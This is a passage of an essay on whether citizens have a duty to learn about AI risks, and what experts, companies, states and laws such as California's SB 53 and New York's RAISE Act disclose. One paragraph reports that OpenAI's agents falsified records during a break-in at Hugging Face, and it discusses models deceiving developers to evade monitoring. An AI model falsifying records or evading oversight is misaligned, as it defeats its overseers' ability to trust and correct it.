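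Marciel's right goes further than freedom of information, which lets people see documents that public bodies hold. During the Covid pandemic, freedom of information gave citizens access to the contracts for buying vaccines, while Marciel's right entitled them to help in understanding the pandemic itself. Citizens also don't have to ask for this help, which matters because people can't request facts they don't know exist.

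The duty to inform citizens falls mainly on journalists. For Marciel, journalists include anyone committed to telling citizens what they need to know, whether or not they work for a newspaper. The duty is moral, not legal, so nobody could sue the New York Times for leaving out a story. The state has to be open about its own work and create the conditions for good journalism, though people disagree about whether that means subsidising the press or leaving it alone.

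Marciel's account has two gaps when applied to AI. He gives the right to people who can take part in a country's politics, so it doesn't help the family in Nairobi. Private companies, which are neither journalists nor the state, also hold much of what citizens need to know about AI. However, he mentions the legal scholar Mark Bovens's proposal that private bodies might have to disclose information of crucial importance to citizens. AI companies' safety tests seem a good example of such information.

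### What experts, companies and states owe

Because second-order assessment is difficult for laypeople, George Barimah proposes that experts do more of the work. They should disclose their qualifications, their record and whether their colleagues agree, and speak in a way that laypeople understand. This takes an expert a few minutes, while a layperson might need days to find the same information. If Yann LeCun followed this advice, he would add to his near-zero estimate that about three quarters of the researchers in the latest large survey gave 1% or more. Geoffrey Hinton would add that nearly half gave less than his 10%. Barimah recognises that experts could mislead people about themselves, so he wants science journalists to check what they say and laypeople to verify it where they can.

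Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb accepted a duty to inform the public after 1945. They founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and what became the Federation of American Scientists, gave public lectures, and published a popular book of essays, *One World or None* (1946). Albert Einstein, who helped them raise money, wanted them to carry the facts of atomic energy to the village square. Their campaign helped put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, but it failed to win international control of the bomb, and the law that created the commission also kept much nuclear knowledge secret. AI researchers can warn people earlier than these physicists, who spoke after they had finished the weapon, but many would risk their salaries and shares by doing so.

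Companies owe citizens research into risks as well as honesty about them, and Vanderheiden uses Talbot Page's argument about liability to show how the law could encourage that research. If a firm has to pay only for harms it should have foreseen, it gains by keeping its research shoddy. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes regardless of what it knew, so it has a reason to look for dangers. Page compares the firm to a gambler who has to pay for a losing bet even if the bet was reasonable. For AI, this incentive works only up to the value of the company's assets, because the company can't pay more than it has.

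States have the heaviest obligation in some ways, because they employ scientists, fund research and can ask national academies for advice. They can also force a company to disclose what it knows, which no citizen can do alone.

### What American laws make public

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier bill. Three American states have since strengthened those obligations.

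The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company these duties cover.

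Other information goes only to the state. About every three months, companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these documents under the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

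The break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted as a critical safety incident. It killed and injured nobody, and it did far less than $1 billion in damage. It could then qualify only if a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, but lawyers could dispute whether that was serious enough. If it was, the state would tell the public only in the anonymous yearly report. Citizens heard of the attack because Hugging Face announced it.

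The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A gradual loss of self-government wouldn't qualify, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A citizen who learned about AI only from these reports might therefore never read that a government could use AI to entrench its own power.

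New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee the companies. The legislature originally wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final limits are $1 million and $3 million.

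The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check that a company follows its own framework. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee), but the final law doesn't. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They will begin in 2028. The law also includes rules on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). But the auditors check only whether a company keeps its promises, so a company that promised very little could pass easily. Akerman calls the Illinois bill "buyer beware" because it requires disclosure and then leaves the public and others to judge for themselves.

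### Staff who know more than the public

Employees may know about dangers that their company hasn't disclosed. In California, companies may not punish safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause. Large companies must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and give them monthly updates on the company's response. But the protection covers only reports to managers, authorised colleagues, the state's attorney general and federal authorities. This rule would not protect the engineer in an earlier example, who told her brother over dinner about skipped safety tests, so she would be taking a risk by telling him even though he might have a duty to listen. Illinois also protects whistleblowers and requires confidential channels for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier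 AI* (2026).

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as it first applied in February 2025, required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough *AI literacy*. The Act's definition of this term includes awareness of AI's risks and extends to people whom AI systems affect, but the duty covered only staff and others who operate the systems on a company's behalf, so companies had no duty to teach voters. In November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed removing companies' general duty and having the Commission and national governments encourage them to train people instead.

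| Law | What the public gets | What only regulators or staff get |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and a yearly anonymous report on incidents | Risks from internal use, individual incident reports and whistleblowers' reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same frameworks and reports on new models | Individual incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frameworks, reports on new models, and audit results under the law's publication rules | Risks from internal use, individual incident reports and whistleblowers' reports |
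| European Union, Article 4 | Nothing directly | Training for staff |

Even the published documents are of little direct use to the bus driver, who won't compare safety frameworks himself. In Marciel's terms, they are more like the vaccine contracts than like information that helps people understand the pandemic. But reporters and researchers can use them to tell him when a company has weakened its promises. A state could also require a two-page summary in plain language, and have ordinary readers test it before the company publishes it.

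### Should voters have to pass an exam?

If others did their part and many citizens still learned nothing, a government might consider forcing them to learn. The harshest method would be to allow only people who pass an exam to vote. John Stuart Mill proposed a milder form of epistocracy in 1861, in which everyone, with some exceptions, would have at least one vote and educated people would have more.

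Exams for voters can be abused, as they were when Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. In Mississippi, an applicant had to interpret a section of the state constitution to the satisfaction of an official, who could choose an easy section for one person and a hard one for another. Congress suspended such tests in 1965. Even a fairly run exam would exclude more poor people than rich ones, because poor people have had less schooling and often have less time to study. Kevin Elliott's mother might well have failed such an exam, though she had a better excuse than almost anyone.

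Someone would also have to write the exam questions, and no definition of political competence is neutral enough for everyone to accept. Experts disagree about some questions on AI, such as whether people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. An official answer would take votes away from people who agreed with the experts on the other side. The examiners could ask only about settled facts, such as whether the White House accord is voluntary, but a person could memorise these without understanding the risk. AI companies would also have a strong interest in influencing the questions.

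Jason Brennan has suggested a version of the voter exam that lets everyone vote. People would state their political preferences, take a short quiz and give details such as their income, sex and race. Statisticians would then estimate what the same population would have chosen if everyone had got full marks, and that choice would win. This answers the complaint that an exam would silence the poor. But people who do well on a quiz may differ from others in ways the form doesn't record, so statisticians could mistake the effects of personality for those of knowledge. If this method were used to decide whether companies should build AI systems that few people can check, voters would also have to accept a government that had lost the ordinary count because of a calculation few of them could check.

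### Lessons and paid time

Compulsory education is much easier to defend, since nearly every country already makes children go to school and bad marks don't take away anyone's right to vote. A few lessons on AI's risks would be a small addition, but they might not achieve much. In 1968 the political scientists Kenneth Langton and Kent Jennings found that civics courses made hardly any difference to most American high school students. Thirty years later, Richard Niemi and Jane Junn found a modest gain in knowledge. Most voters left school long ago, and lessons about AI go out of date quickly. A government might also use the lessons to praise its own policy, which is a reason to let outsiders and randomly chosen citizens check the material.

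Making adults attend classes would be harder to justify, because ten hours in a classroom could cost a single mother more than a day's wages. Paying her to attend would be fairer. In *Deliberation Day* (2004), Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a national holiday before each presidential election, on which citizens would discuss the main issues in small groups and question representatives of the parties. Each participant would receive $150. If 50 million people came, the payments alone would cost $7.5 billion. And if AI were one of ten subjects, each person would spend less than an hour on it, while orientation takes five to fifteen hours.

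The holiday would still weaken the best excuse for not learning, which is lack of time. Courts go further by paying jurors and compelling them to attend. A government could do the same for a mini-public on AI, which would then include many of the busy people who now decline. Paying and compelling a hundred members would be a modest burden on the country, but doing so for every adult would be a huge one, and those forced to attend might not listen.

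### Reproach

People also enforce moral duties by criticising each other. Vanderheiden defends such criticism as a way to cure ignorance, because he shares Cheshire Calhoun's worry that people take silence for approval. If a man boasts that he has never thought about AI's dangers and never will, and nobody objects, his friends may conclude that this is fine. An objection from one of them would at least show the others that somebody thinks there is a duty.

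People can criticise one another's ignorance without an official exam, and a critic can take account of what she knows about the person. She can criticise the man who boasts and leave alone the nurse whose father is dying. But such criticism is often unfair. "You should educate yourself" frequently means "you should agree with me", and someone who hears it that way may stop listening or pretend to know more than he does. A critic who cares about the duty should therefore be willing to criticise an ignorant ally too.

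Vanderheiden also draws on Iris Young, who wrote about the responsibility of people who buy clothes from sweatshops. Young cared less about who deserved blame for the past than about getting people to act together in the future. A woman following this approach might say to her brother, "I didn't know this either. Will you read it with me before we vote?" That would probably work better than an accusation, and it's fairer if she was just as ignorant a month ago.

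### Does the duty let companies off?

Emphasizing citizens' duties may suit AI companies. In 1971 the American campaign group Keep America Beautiful broadcast an advertisement telling viewers that people start pollution and people can stop it. Drinks and packaging makers supported the group, and many of them opposed laws requiring bottle deposits. Viewers who felt guilty about litter were less likely to ask why there were so many throwaway bottles. An AI company could similarly pay for courses on using its products responsibly while lobbying against outside tests, and after an accident it could say that the public had known the risks.

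Telling people to study is also insulting if they have no influence over the result. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a "Right to AI", a right to help govern AI systems, including deciding their purposes and how much risk is acceptable. Their proposals include local councils and public audits. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", on which informing and consulting people both count as tokenism, because those in power can listen and then do as they like. By that measure, even perfect disclosure laws would leave citizens near the bottom of the ladder.

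These are good reasons to watch who is preaching the duty and what they leave out, but they don't show that citizens have no duty. Giving one person responsibility doesn't take it away from another. If a manufacturer sells a car with bad brakes, the driver must still check that nobody is standing behind it, and the driver's checking doesn't make the manufacturer any less guilty. Vanderheiden quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's warning that if only the state takes responsibility, other associations lose the ability to practise it. Vanderheiden adds that citizens who know nothing about a harm can hardly criticise a state that ignores it.

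Part of the citizen's duty on AI is to make sure that companies and governments do theirs. A voter who knows that an audit covers only a company's own promises can ask her representative for a stricter one. If all citizens left the subject to companies and the state, the companies would have less reason to keep even their existing promises.

A citizen who tries to learn about a danger but fails because a company concealed it is not at fault. The company must still tell the truth and make its systems safe even if a citizen never tries to learn, just as a surgeon must operate carefully on a patient who didn't read the leaflet.
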